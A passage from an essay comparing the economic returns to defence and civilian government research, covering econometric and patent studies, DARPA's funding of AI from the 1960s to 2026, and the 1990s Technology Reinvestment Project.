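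The speed of the effect is a larger problem. In the same model, military research raises GDP by $14.52 per dollar within a year, long before most of the research could have led to products. Ciaffi and colleagues describe what they measure as mainly a demand effect, in which the government buys research, the people it pays spend their wages, and firms invest to meet the extra demand. If so, the similarity of the two figures is weak evidence that military and civilian knowledge are equally useful. Fieldhouse and Mertens, who used much of the same data, found no significant change in GDP in the first years after an increase in civilian research.

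### Firms, patents and secrecy

Studies that use national data can observe only one country, the United States. The economist Arnaud Dyèvre instead used data on firms, which provided more than 7,000 observations. In Clancy's example of the method, if the Energy Department and a company both hold patents on solar panels, the department's research is probably relevant to that company. Dyèvre used such links to test whether firms became more productive after the agencies closest to their technology received more money. A 1 per cent increase in relevant government research raised a firm's productivity by about 0.024 per cent after five years.

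This result is not directly comparable with the elasticities above because it refers to annual spending, not the accumulated stock. It supports the general finding that public research makes firms more productive, using a method with different weaknesses. It does not separate defence from civilian research, so it does not help in choosing between them.

Patents can also show how military knowledge reaches civilian inventors, because a patent has to cite the earlier inventions it builds on. *The Diffusion of Military Technology* counted later citations without separating those in military patents from those in civilian ones. *Dual use inventions* (Caviggioli, De Marco and colleagues, 2022) did separate them, for 63,615 military inventions from 2002 to 2012. It identified military inventions by patent category, owner and keywords, and called an invention dual-use if at least one later civilian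 patent cited it.

By this test, 42 per cent of the inventions were dual-use. The share was 26 per cent in the category that contains weapons and ammunition, 57 per cent in medical technology and 64 per cent in electrical engineering. It also varied by country, from 65 per cent for inventions first filed in the United States to 5 per cent for those first filed in Russia. Earlier research cited in the paper describes a Soviet tradition, still influential in Russia, of keeping military and civilian research apart. Patent offices also handle citations differently, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

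The first civilian citation came after 3.6 years on average, but the real delay between military research and civilian benefit is longer. The average leaves out inventions that no civilian patent had cited when the data were collected, and a civilian patent may come years before a product. Most patents never lead to a successful product, and a citation is weak evidence of influence. In a survey of inventors that Caviggioli and colleagues mention, only about half of citations reflected a real transfer of knowledge. The 42 per cent is therefore best read as the share of patented military inventions with some visible link to civilian technology, not as the share of defence research with civilian value.

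Secrecy is the most common explanation for why defence research might benefit the economy less than civilian research. Armed forces classify results to stay ahead of their opponents, whereas NASA and the National Institutes of Health have offices whose job is to get results into commercial use. Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest secrecy as a reason for the weak results they found for defence research, but they did not test it. A test would have to compare classified defence research with similar defence research that was open from the start.

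Patent data cannot settle whether secrecy reduces spillovers from military research, because the most secret inventions are missing. Among the military inventions that governments and contractors chose to patent, the first civilian citation came on average only 15 days later than the first military one. This suggests that civilian inventors are not much slower to use military knowledge once they can see it. If secrecy does reduce spillovers, most of the loss is probably in work that never becomes public.

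Other barriers to civilian use would remain even if the military classified less. Contractors do not always own the results of their research, so they may have little reason to develop a civilian product. Some large companies, including Boeing, have kept their military and civilian divisions separate, partly for accounting reasons. Publishing a result may also raise its civilian value but lower its military value. The Pentagon faced this trade-off over the accuracy of the civilian GPS signal.

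### How a lower elasticity can produce a higher return

Erken, Every and Remmen (2025), of the Dutch bank Rabobank, reached the opposite conclusion from Fieldhouse and Mertens. Their paper, *The economic returns on defense R&D*, covers 19 OECD countries from 1981 to 2021 and estimates that defence research returns $8.10 to $9.40 per dollar, against $1.50 to $1.70 for non-defence research. However, their estimated elasticities are higher for non-defence research. A 1 per cent increase in non-defence research raises productivity by 0.14 to 0.23 per cent, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 per cent for defence research.

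The two results are consistent because the return is the elasticity divided by the research stock as a share of GDP. Most of these countries do very little defence research, so a 1 per cent increase costs almost nothing. Their non-defence category also appears to include research by private companies, which makes it much larger than civilian government research. If the paper uses the same formula, its figures imply a defence stock of about 1 per cent of GDP and a non-defence stock of 9 to 14 per cent. The non-defence elasticity is twice as high, but it is divided by a number more than ten times as large, so the non-defence return is lower.

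A country that spends almost nothing on research probably has good projects left to fund, so it is reasonable to expect a high return there. But the size of the effect here comes from applying one elasticity to very different countries. In 2022 the United States spent 0.32 per cent of GDP on defence research and Sweden 0.01 per cent. If their defence research stocks, as shares of GDP, differed in the same proportion, a defence research dollar would earn 32 times as much in Sweden as in the United States, which is hard to believe.

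Most of the estimated benefit also comes from abroad. A country's own defence research accounts for only 0.01 to 0.02 of the elasticity, and the rest appears when all of its trading partners or allies increase their research together. The United States accounts for most of that foreign research. It spends $65 billion to $70 billion a year on defence research, compared with $7 billion to $10 billion for the other 18 countries combined. On these estimates, a European government that increased its defence research while its partners and allies did not could expect about $1.40 to $1.90 per dollar at home, instead of $8 or $9.

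The ranking is sensitive to which research stocks the elasticities are divided by. The next table combines the domestic elasticities from Erken and colleagues with the average post-war American stocks from Fieldhouse and Mertens. The non-defence stock is the sum of the business stock (6.3 per cent of GDP) and the civilian government stock (3.9 per cent).

| Type of research | Elasticity | Stock, % of GDP | Gross annual return |
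|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian government research, American estimate | 0.06 | 3.9 | 154% |
| Defence research, Rabobank elasticity | 0.01–0.02 | 2.7 | 37–74% |
| All non-defence research, Rabobank elasticity | 0.04–0.07 | 10.2 | 39–69% |

With these stocks, defence loses its large advantage and the two Rabobank ranges are almost the same. Defence would move ahead again with recent American figures, because business research has grown to almost 15 per cent of GDP. Neither change reflects new evidence about what defence research produces. The Rabobank study also does not compare two government programmes, since its non-defence figure mixes public research with a larger amount of private research. Fieldhouse and Mertens looked at civilian government research alone and found a return more than twice as high as either Rabobank range.

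If the defence stock is 1 per cent of GDP, even an error of 0.01 in the elasticity changes the estimated return by one dollar per dollar spent. Erken and colleagues review earlier studies of defence research, which found elasticities that were insignificant or even negative. Some of those studies had poor data and used all government research as a stand-in for defence research, but their results show that the estimate can easily move by more than 0.01.

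### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Countries and years | Separate defence estimate? | How far ahead it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | United States, 1948–2021 | Yes | 15 years |
| Moretti and colleagues | OECD industries, 23 years; French firms, 1980–2015 | Yes, but possibly mixed with civilian money | Mainly the next year |
| Antolin-Diaz and Surico | United States, 1890–2015 | For military spending, not for defence research | 15 years |
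| Ciaffi and colleagues | United States, 1947–2018 | Yes | 8 years |
| Erken and colleagues | 19 OECD countries, 1981–2021 | Yes | Long run, with no fixed limit |

Much of the disagreement among studies of defence research comes from how many years of effects each one measures. Most find that private research, productivity or GDP rises in the first five to eight years after an increase in defence research. Fieldhouse and Mertens also find this, and their results differ from the others only in later years. The early gains are real benefits if they last, but they could also come from the spending itself or from factories working harder to fill military orders.

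The studies cover different periods, which matters because the world wars were so unusual. Antolin-Diaz and Surico include wartime research. Fieldhouse and Mertens start after 1945 and so leave it out, although they accept that it may have contributed to the rapid productivity growth of the 1950s. The postwar results are less precise, but they probably deserve more weight in setting a peacetime defence research budget.

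The returns to defence and civilian research are hard to separate because the two budgets change together. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that civilian research capital rose by up to 93 cents for each extra dollar of defence research capital, while Ciaffi and colleagues found that civilian research fell after military research rose. Both studies use American data for nearly the same years, so at least one probably attributes some of the effect to the wrong budget. If civilian research usually rises alongside defence research, a study that leaves it out will overstate the returns to defence research.

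Defence and civilian budgets also fund different types of work. Up to 66 cents of each extra defence dollar went to development, while up to 32 cents of each extra civilian dollar went to basic research and 20 cents to applied research. Basic research tends to have more uses outside the project that paid for it, which may explain part of the civilian advantage. None of these studies compares basic research funded by the Pentagon with basic research funded by a civilian agency, which would show whether the purpose of the funding matters. They therefore give little guidance on whether the Pentagon's university grants are a better or worse investment than those of the National Science Foundation.

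Fifteen years may be too short a period to capture the returns to defence research. A study that followed productivity for 15 years after the first GPS budget would have recorded the cost and almost none of the benefit. But even if longer records showed large gains, gains that arrive so late are worth much less today than the same gains arriving sooner.

There is good evidence that civilian government research pays for itself several times over, but much weaker evidence that defence research pays for itself through economic gains alone. The best guess is that an average dollar of civilian research has raised productivity more than an average dollar of defence research, mainly because only the civilian gains appear consistently in the postwar data at long horizons. The size of the gap is unknown, and these averages cover many decades and programmes, so they could be a poor guide to the return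 on the next dollar.

### The value of security

These studies also leave out some benefits of civilian research. A treatment that adds ten years to a retired person's life is a large benefit but hardly affects business productivity. For defence, however, the unmeasured benefit is the main reason for the spending.

The estimates can still show how much security value defence research would need to provide to match civilian research. Fieldhouse and Mertens calculate the value today of all the future output from a dollar of research by dividing its annual return by 0.23, the sum of the 7 per cent interest rate and the 16 per cent annual loss of value. On the simple figures used earlier, a dollar of civilian research is worth $1.54 ÷ 0.23, or about $6.70. If the defence elasticity is 0.01, a dollar of defence research is worth $0.37 ÷ 0.23, or about $1.60. Leaving aside any security value of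 the civilian research, the defence dollar would then have to buy about $5 of security to be the better choice. If the defence elasticity is 0.04, the required amount falls to about 25 cents.

The existing data are not enough to determine which of these is closer to the truth. Better productivity data would narrow the estimate of how much the security benefits must be worth to justify the spending, but would not measure how much security the research had produced. If a new missile-defence system deters an attack, factories keep producing as before, so the system's main benefit never appears in the productivity figures.

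## DARPA and artificial intelligence from the 1960s to 2026

National averages mix the purpose of research money with the kind of work it pays for, but the two are easier to tell apart when looking at one agency and one field. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, provided most of the American government's support for artificial intelligence (AI) from the 1960s through the 1990s, and it changed the terms several times. It began with grants that had few fixed objectives and later demanded military results. It now works beside private companies that spend far more than it does.

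### How the agency works

The Pentagon created DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The agency was called ARPA until 1972 and again for a few years in the 1990s. It runs no laboratories. About 100 programme managers spend its money, mainly through contracts, and in fiscal 2020 companies received 62 per cent and universities 18 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). Congress gave the agency $4.32 billion for fiscal 2026, and the president requested $5.04 billion for 2027, DARPA reports.

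DARPA's programme managers usually come from universities or companies and stay for three to five years, so about a quarter of them leave each year. A manager can invent a programme, choose who will do the work and end projects that are going badly. The head of the technical office and the agency's director must agree, but there are few other layers of approval. Managers may ask outside experts to review proposals but are not required to. Programme managers at the National Science Foundation generally inherit existing programmes, must convene review panels and choose projects mainly by the panels' rankings.

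Before a programme starts, its manager sets milestones, and the agency uses progress towards them to decide whether to keep funding it. Most projects get three to five years, which is meant to be just long enough to find out whether an idea is feasible. This combination of short-term managers with wide discretion and projects that end quickly is known as the ARPA model.

DARPA is also separate from the Army, Navy and Air Force, so it can fund work that none of them has formally asked for. This makes the transition stage harder, because somebody then has to persuade a service to buy a technology it never requested. The Congressional Research Service also lists complaints that rapid turnover weakens institutional memory, so new managers may repeat old work, and that managers often recruit their successors from the same circle of researchers.

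The agency accepts that ambitious research will sometimes fail. It once funded studies of telepathy for espionage and a "mechanical elephant" to carry loads through the jungles of Vietnam. A later director shut down the elephant project before Congress could notice it. This tolerance of failure makes the ARPA model hard to evaluate. Milestones measure whether a programme did what its manager planned, not whether the money would have achieved more elsewhere, and supporters can count almost any single failure as healthy risk-taking.

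### Open-ended grants and the ARPANET

AI began with private funding rather than as a military project. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field, and companies paid for their own researchers to attend. The Air Force did pay for almost all of the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic and is often called the first successful AI program. These details come from *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing. IBM had been an early supporter of AI, but an internal report in about 1960 argued strongly against backing it broadly.

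In 1962 DARPA opened its Information Processing Techniques Office, and AI research grew from a few small projects into a large field. The office's first head, J.C.R. Licklider, justified the spending by arguing that AI would be essential for advanced systems for commanding troops. On those grounds, he and his successors funded work on language, theorem proving, pattern recognition and graphics. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a project on sharing one computer among many users spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. The National Research Council writes that for the first 10 to 15 years, leading researchers could regard their work as "essentially unfettered by immediate applications".

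Most of the money went to MIT, Carnegie Mellon University, Stanford University and the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI). These institutions trained many of the researchers who later built AI groups elsewhere. Some of the most useful results were by-products, such as the programming language LISP. John McCarthy designed it at MIT in the late 1950s, in a project housed in a military-funded laboratory, because existing languages handled logical formulas poorly. LISP needed a way to reclaim computer memory automatically, and it influenced the design of many later languages, including Java.

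The same office built the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. By the mid-1960s, the office was paying for computers at several universities, but these computers could not easily share programs or data. Robert Taylor, who headed the office, proposed a network to connect them, and the first message travelled from the University of California, Los Angeles, to SRI in October 1969. The ARPANET divided data into small packets, sent them separately and reassembled them on arrival. DARPA mainly wanted its researchers to share expensive machines. Earlier work at RAND on a similar idea aimed to create a network that would survive a nuclear attack, and this aim is often wrongly attributed to DARPA.

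Civilian researchers also had the central idea, packet switching. Donald Davies worked it out independently at Britain's National Physical Laboratory and built a small network there, but he never had the money for a national one. CYCLADES, a French civilian network, influenced the rules that DARPA-funded researchers later wrote for connecting different networks, but France stopped funding it in the late 1970s. From the mid-1980s the US National Science Foundation paid for the network that carried most academic traffic, and private companies took over in 1995. DARPA's particular contribution was to pay for a large working system early. The civilian bodies that tried to do this lacked DARPA's budget and patience, though a civilian agency with both might have succeeded.

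### The demand for a military purpose

In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from funding research that lacked a "direct and apparent" relationship to a specific military function. Its sponsor, Senator Mike Mansfield, wanted the money for non-military science to go to civilian agencies instead, which is in effect what critics of defence research still recommend.

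The amendment had a smaller effect than histories of AI often suggest when they treat it as the end of free research. Congress softened the wording a year later, so that research needed only a "potential" relationship to a military function. The Pentagon transferred several basic computing programmes to the National Science Foundation. DARPA's payments to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, but researchers had to write more interim reports and show more tangible results.

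Other factors also affected DARPA's AI funding in these years. Lawrence Roberts, who took over the computing office in 1969, gave AI its own line in the budget, which exposed it to closer questioning from the Pentagon and Congress. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical review of AI for Britain's research council. The Pentagon set up its own panel to assess AI, and DARPA then moved money out of robotics and towards work tied to military missions. SRI, which had developed Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its own actions, suffered most. Shakey's methods for planning and machine vision proved lasting, but critics now judged the work by its practical military use. The surviving evidence does not show how much of this shift the amendment caused.

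Speech recognition shows how closer supervision could affect a field where progress was slow. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to a system that would understand continuous speech. The ARPA model allowed him to do this against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. His own advisers recommended a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, a small group of speakers and no background noise. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest to the goal and may have exceeded it, but nobody had settled the details of the test beforehand. People disagreed about whether the programme had succeeded, and DARPA cancelled the planned second phase.

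IBM continued the speech research. When DARPA returned to the field on a large scale in 1984, its managers and researchers agreed on the tests in advance, and the government's standards laboratory helped run yearly comparisons. Companies and foreign universities also took part, and the best methods spread quickly among the participants. Critics thought the yearly contests discouraged unusual approaches.

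Two Carnegie Mellon students from the 1970s programme, James and Janet Baker, had meanwhile founded Dragon Systems, which later won DARPA contracts. In 1997, 26 years after Roberts's decision, the company began selling a program that transcribed ordinary continuous dictation. An evaluation in 1976, long before this product existed, could reasonably have recorded the speech programme as a failure. The technique that succeeded used statistics instead of rules of grammar, and researchers credit part of its theory to mathematicians at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which also worked for the Pentagon.

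### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA announced Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme with a planned budget of $1 billion. It was partly a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a civilian programme to build intelligent computers. DARPA wanted advances in machine vision, speech, chips and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists). To interest the armed services, it organised the work around three demonstrations: an assistant for Air Force pilots, a driverless vehicle for the Army and a battle-management system for the Navy.

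About 60 per cent of the money went to industry. More than 20 of the 30 main contractors on software and AI were established defence companies. The next table, calculated from figures in the National Research Council's history, shows how the programme changed federal spending on AI.

| Federal AI research, $ million | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44.1 | 63.1 | 81.5 | 85.5 | 86.0 |
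| Applied research outside Strategic Computing | 12.5 | 31.0 | 54.5 | 79.5 | 73.0 |
| Strategic Computing | 49.0 | 63.0 | 116.0 | 92.0 | 115.0 |
| Total | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252.0 | 257.0 | 274.0 |
| Defence share of basic research | 73% | 74% | 71% | 69% | 59% |

Strategic Computing spent about $435 million on AI in these five years, while funding for basic AI research nearly doubled. DARPA's basic AI funding rose from $21.6 million to $36 million, but civilian agencies' spending grew faster, from $12 million to $35 million. By 1988 civilian agencies were paying for about 40 per cent of basic AI research, and the Pentagon was paying for 95 per cent of applied AI research.

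The demonstrations were disappointing. The driverless vehicle followed a test road near Denver at up to about 20 kilometres an hour, but it had trouble with shadows and changes in the light, and DARPA ended the project before it produced anything the Army could use. The pilot's assistant worked in simulators but never entered service. The Navy system did best, with prototypes running at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii. Contractors had trouble with the AI and with fitting it into larger systems. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the programme, identifies one difficulty as the huge store of "common sense" knowledge that expert systems would have needed.

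Commercial results were mixed too. The programme attracted private investment to companies selling expert systems and computers built to run LISP, but cheaper general-purpose workstations soon destroyed the market for LISP machines. Japan's civilian Fifth Generation project also did not produce the commercial machines its planners had hoped for, which suggests that the technology was more of a problem than the military aims.

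During the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991, the armed forces used DART, a DARPA-funded computer program, to plan the movement of troops and supplies. A former director of the agency reportedly said that it "justified ARPA's entire investment in artificial-intelligence technology". The claim may be right, but the former director had an interest in making it, and the National Research Council repeats it without a calculation to support it.

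The National Research Council concluded that the returns on public investment in AI were "clearly enormous", but its evidence does not support so firm a conclusion. Its chapter relies mainly on published accounts and on interviews with leaders of AI research centres, many of which DARPA had funded. The Council treated national security as outside the chapter's scope, acknowledged that the economic benefits are hard to measure, and did not consider what civilian agencies would have achieved with the money. The chapter does make a good case that patient public funding created a field when companies were losing interest, but this supports public funding in general and only partly supports military funding.

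### Driverless cars, Siri and software repair

For its next attempt at a driverless vehicle, DARPA offered a $1 million prize in March 2004 to the team whose vehicle could drive itself across about 230 kilometres of the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle covered 12 kilometres. When DARPA repeated the race in 2005 with a prize of $2 million, five vehicles finished, led by Stanford's. In 2007 Carnegie Mellon's team won a third contest, held on mock city streets with other traffic.

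In the first two races, the prize format shifted financial risk from DARPA to the teams and their backers. Teams raised most of their own money from sponsors and universities, and DARPA paid only for success. The contests also gave a small research community a public test and a deadline. In 2009 Google started the driverless-car project that became Waymo. Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team and already worked at Google, ran the project, and several other competitors joined him. Military progress was slower. Congress had set a goal that a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles should operate without crews by 2015, but the Army fell far short. Battlefields lack the marked lanes, maps and paying passengers found on civilian roads.

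Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones, came from a more conventional programme. In 2003 DARPA hired SRI to lead the development of an office assistant that would learn from its user, hoping it would help commanders overloaded with information. The project, called CALO, involved more than 300 researchers over five years. In 2007 SRI set up a separate company to develop a consumer assistant, and Apple bought the company in 2010. Siri used only part of CALO's work, and its makers added a great deal of their own. DARPA contributed by bringing together specialists in speech, planning and learning for several years before anyone was selling such a product.

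In September 2018 DARPA announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion over several years that combined new and existing programmes. The agency described a first wave of AI systems that followed hand-written rules and a second that learned statistical patterns from data. It wanted a third wave of systems that could explain their decisions and adapt to new situations. Private laboratories mostly built much larger second-wave systems instead, and this work produced the language models that now dominate the field. Companies found these systems extremely useful despite the weaknesses DARPA had identified.

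In the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, DARPA asked teams to build AI systems that would find and repair flaws in open-source software, the freely shared code on which hospitals, utilities and many companies depend. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied access to their models or computing services. In the final, the seven remaining systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and correctly repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws in the software. The teams' tools are now free for anyone to use and adapt, according to DARPA's *About the Information Processing Techniques Office*.

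Of all these programmes, the AI Cyber Challenge probably comes closest to serving national-security and civilian aims with the same funding, because the armed forces and civilian bodies run much of the same software. It also carried a risk that driverless cars do not, because a tool that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. The release favoured defenders to some extent, because the systems wrote repairs as well as finding flaws.

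### Neural networks and civilian money

Neural networks, the most important line of AI research, developed largely outside DARPA's main programmes. They are systems of simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. The Office of Naval Research helped pay for an early version, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. Neural networks then fell out of favour, and through the 1970s and early 1980s DARPA put most of its AI money into programs that reasoned with symbols and rules.

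Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, left Carnegie Mellon for the University of Toronto in 1987. He has said he moved partly because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money at a time when it paid for most American AI research. In interviews he has also mentioned his dislike of the Reagan administration's policies, especially in Central America, and the appeal of a Canadian post that left him free to do research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which has public and private funding, helped pay for the post.

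Geoffrey Hinton had accepted some military money. In the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams acknowledged support from the Office of Naval Research. Defence money also helped Carnegie Mellon build a neural network that steered a van in the late 1980s.

The claim that civilian money sustained the field is strongest for the following two decades. Bell Laboratories, a private research centre, employed Yann LeCun, whose networks learned to read handwritten digits. In 2004 the Canadian institute started a small programme, led by Hinton, that brought together LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers when many colleagues thought neural networks were a dead end. DARPA started a programme on deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, at the end of that decade. In 2012 Hinton and two students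 won an image-recognition contest by such a wide margin that much of the field turned to neural networks.

Most civilian agencies neglected neural networks too, so this history does not show that they choose better. It does show the danger of one funder dominating a field, since a programme manager with wide freedom can rescue an unpopular idea or ignore it. Hinton's case also shows that when most of the money for a subject comes from the military, some able people will go elsewhere to work on it. Budget figures do not capture that loss, and a civilian funder can keep such people.

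### Military aims in calls for basic research

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) argue in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* that the Pentagon's calls for grant applications contain military aims even when they are labelled basic research. This challenges a defence often made by researchers who accept Pentagon grants, that they do basic research and do not work on weapons.

They started with 46,175 calls for proposals from the government's grants website and kept the 9,292 that came from the Defense Department. After discarding other file formats, they had 7,187 PDF documents, issued between late 2007 and late 2023. They used software to search the text, match successive editions of the same call and sort passages into 40 topics. This helped them choose documents to read closely, mainly from three long-running basic research programmes and from DARPA.

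A 2024 call for university fellowships, for example, asks for ambitious "blue sky" research and quotes the official definition of basic research, but then says that the work must relate to long-term national security needs. An Army call for research on laser sensing suggests that the results could help aim artillery. Widder and colleagues also describe a recurring formula in which a call praises a technique's success so far, then asks researchers to solve the one problem that keeps it from working in military conditions.

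Their best evidence that such calls can redirect research comes from comparing the fellowship call across years. In 2016 its neuroscience section included brain–machine interfaces to help people recover from brain injuries. In later years the interfaces were meant to connect soldiers to AI systems, and much of the section was about applying knowledge of the brain to AI design. A neuroscientist applying then would have had reason to propose different work from one applying in 2016.

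The evidence also has limits, some of which Widder and colleagues acknowledge. They chose examples to raise questions and did not try to measure the whole collection, so they do not report how many basic-research calls mention weapons. They studied what the Pentagon asked for, not which proposals it accepted or what the researchers then did. They did not compare the calls with those of civilian agencies, which also try to attract research that serves their public missions.

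The Pentagon and academic researchers influenced each other. In several funding calls, the Pentagon adopted techniques soon after academics had made them popular. In some calls from 2017 and 2018, by contrast, it dismissed deep learning for its "crippling fragility", and in several it barred applicants from using it. Within a few years, its calls described AI as inevitable. In this case the military followed the field, and anyone who had relied on its earlier judgement would have missed the main advance of the decade.

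Defenders of military funding reply that researchers have kept wide freedom and published openly. The early history supports them, as does a 1985 presidential directive requiring agencies to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted wherever possible. Carnegie Mellon, which gets 42 per cent of its research money from the Pentagon, requires by default that researchers be free to publish. This defence is a good response to the charge of secrecy but a weaker one to Widder and colleagues, because a researcher can publish everything and still have chosen the question to suit the funder. Researchers' freedom also varied over time. SRI's roboticists had wide freedom in 1968 but much less by 1975.

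A newer worry is that AI research may not stay open. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point out that the gap between civilian and military uses of AI is unusually small. They expect governments to respond by restricting publication, travel and international collaboration. Controls on exports of AI chips already exist, but most of the research restrictions they describe are possible scenarios. If governments impose them, they may also apply to civilian-funded work, and moving a grant from the Pentagon to a civilian agency would then not protect the research from them.

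### A public agency beside a private frontier

In the 1960s DARPA could transform AI with a few million dollars a year. Annual capital investment by Alphabet, Google's parent company, is now around 20 times DARPA's entire budget, and most of it goes on data centres and servers. No research agency can compete with that in building large models, and DARPA does not try to.

In May 2026 DARPA renamed its computing office the Information Processing Techniques Office, the name it had in Licklider's time. According to DARPA (2026), the office's current work includes AI, secure computer systems and ways to find hidden weaknesses in supply chains and power grids. The office also wants AI that uses much less energy, so that soldiers can run it far from a data centre. Companies whose customers have reliable electricity and fast connections have less reason to solve that problem, although phone and car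 makers have some reason to.

DARPA's general argument for its role, set out in *AI Forge* (2026), is that important security problems get too little attention because they have no immediate commercial use. The National Science Foundation is a partner in the programme, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation works closely with both. Together with AI companies and officials from military and intelligence agencies, the three organisations chose 15 problems in three areas. Interpretability research tries to make an AI system's behaviour understandable to people. Control research looks for evidence that a system will stay within set limits. Research on adversarial robustness aims to keep a system working properly during a deliberate attack.

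Hospitals, banks and power companies would benefit from progress in all three areas, so the programme's civilian value could be high. But this weakens the argument that private companies have no reason to do the work, since their customers also want reliable systems and the leading companies already study these subjects. The stronger argument for public funding is that university researchers can publish useful methods and test several companies' models, if the companies let them, whereas a company can keep a method secret or neglect an embarrassing weakness in its own product.

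That condition gives the companies considerable influence over the programme. Eight of them joined the workshop that defined the problems, and universities will need their models and computing power. DARPA's web page for the programme tells companies that they can use the country's best university talent to work on shared problems and help shape how the government will verify AI systems. If a company would have paid for the same research anyway, public money has replaced private money. Otherwise, the programme may be a cheap way to get research that benefits everyone. DARPA could make the second outcome more likely by choosing questions whose answers a company might not welcome.

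The length of the grants is a more familiar concern. According to DARPA's request for information, awards will range from $750,000 to $3 million or more and last at most a year. In the 1960s, MIT's AI researchers received about $770,000 a year (roughly $8 million today) from a single project, and the support continued for years. Short projects suit a field that changes every few months, and the partners plan to revise their list of problems every six months. But one-year grants are poorly suited to slow problems. Speech recognition would have missed a one-year deadline many times over, and nobody yet knows whether understanding how a large AI system works internally will take one year or twenty.

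In an undated count, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists 129 participating institutions for the forum that will run the projects, but no active projects or published results. The National Science Foundation is already a partner, so the military's particular contribution is its knowledge of how AI fails in dangerous conditions and programme managers who can move quickly. A civilian agency could also employ such managers, and several governments have tried to create one that does.

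## The Technology Reinvestment Project of the 1990s

Civilian uses of DARPA's early AI research were mostly a by-product. In 1993 the agency, then called ARPA, took charge of the Technology Reinvestment Project, which had to serve military and civilian users from the start. The project shared the cost of developing products that companies could sell to both groups. The government put about $1.1 billion into it. The Pentagon closed it after less than four years, under pressure from Congress.

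### The law and the rules

Congress created the project's eight component programmes in the Defense Conversion, Reinvestment, and Transition Assistance Act of 1992, when military spending was falling after the Cold War. President George H. W. Bush's administration resisted carrying them out, but President Clinton's administration launched them in early 1993.

| Type of work | Fiscal 1993, $ million | Whole project, $ million |
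|---|---|---|
| Developing technology with military and civilian uses | 261.7 | 846 |
| Spreading existing technology and business methods, mainly to small manufacturers | 190.4 | 233 |
| Manufacturing education and training | 28.6 | 60 |
| Total | 480.7 | 1,139 |

*The Technology Reinvestment Project* (Schmidt, 1993), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, attributes the project's funding from the defence budget partly to an accounting rule. A 1990 law set separate ceilings for defence and domestic spending up to fiscal 1993. Domestic spending had nearly reached its ceiling, but defence spending had not. A civilian agency would have had little room for the money that year, so the realistic alternative was probably another defence programme or none at all.

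A council of six agencies, chaired by ARPA's director, ran the competitions. The other members were the Commerce, Energy and Transportation departments, NASA and the National Science Foundation. For the first two competitions, the Army, Navy and Air Force had no seats on the council and no say in which technologies it asked for.

Most applicants had to form teams and pay at least half the cost of their project. In theory, a company with its own money at risk would choose carefully and give up on an approach that was not working. Schmidt pointed out that this rule had gaps, since some of the programmes let applicants count money from other federal agencies, and company research that the Pentagon had partly paid for, towards their half. Jay Stowsky's *The Dual-Use Dilemma* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1997) reports that each project dollar drew an average of $1.33 from non-federal sources.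 Applicants for development awards also had to show that the technology could survive commercially within five years without further federal help.

### Cheaper weapons and help for defence firms

Supporters claimed that the project would make military technology cheaper by attaching it to larger civilian markets. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Dual Use Research Project Report* (1996) gives an example from the Gulf War. A GPS receiver built for the military would have cost $34,000 and taken about 18 months to deliver, so the Pentagon bought commercial receivers that performed slightly less well for $1,300 each.

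The project tried to repeat this with infrared sensors, which let soldiers see in the dark. Existing sensors needed cooling equipment and cost $30,000 to $40,000 each, which made them too expensive to issue to every soldier. The armed forces bought about 10,000 a year, but the potential civilian market, which included firefighters and police, was around 100,000. ARPA funded three different approaches to an uncooled sensor costing between $1,000 and $10,000.

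The other claim was that the project would help firms and workers who were losing defence orders. Clinton called it "Operation Restore Jobs" in April 1993, but it was far too small to do that. Schmidt cited an estimate that cuts in military spending would eliminate 1.4 million defence-related jobs between 1992 and 1998. By 1997 the annual defence budget would be about $77 billion lower than in 1992, after inflation, and the project would put back about $0.5 billion. She thought the project might at least keep some scientists and engineers with defence expertise in work. According to Stowsky, the officials who designed the project never thought of it as a jobs programme, but the White House kept describing it as one.

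The two claims also implied support for different companies. The cheapest supplier of a military component might be a commercial electronics firm that had never needed help, while the firms losing orders were often high-cost contractors with little experience of ordinary customers. Requiring companies to form teams was one way to address this, since a defence company could learn marketing and low-cost manufacturing from a commercial partner.

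Clinton's emphasis changed within a year. In *Statement on the Technology Reinvestment Project* (1993), he presented the awards as a way of "restoring America's industrial competitiveness". In *Statement on Technology Reinvestment Awards* (1994), he stressed that the armed forces needed commercial technology to stay the most powerful in the world.

### The first competition

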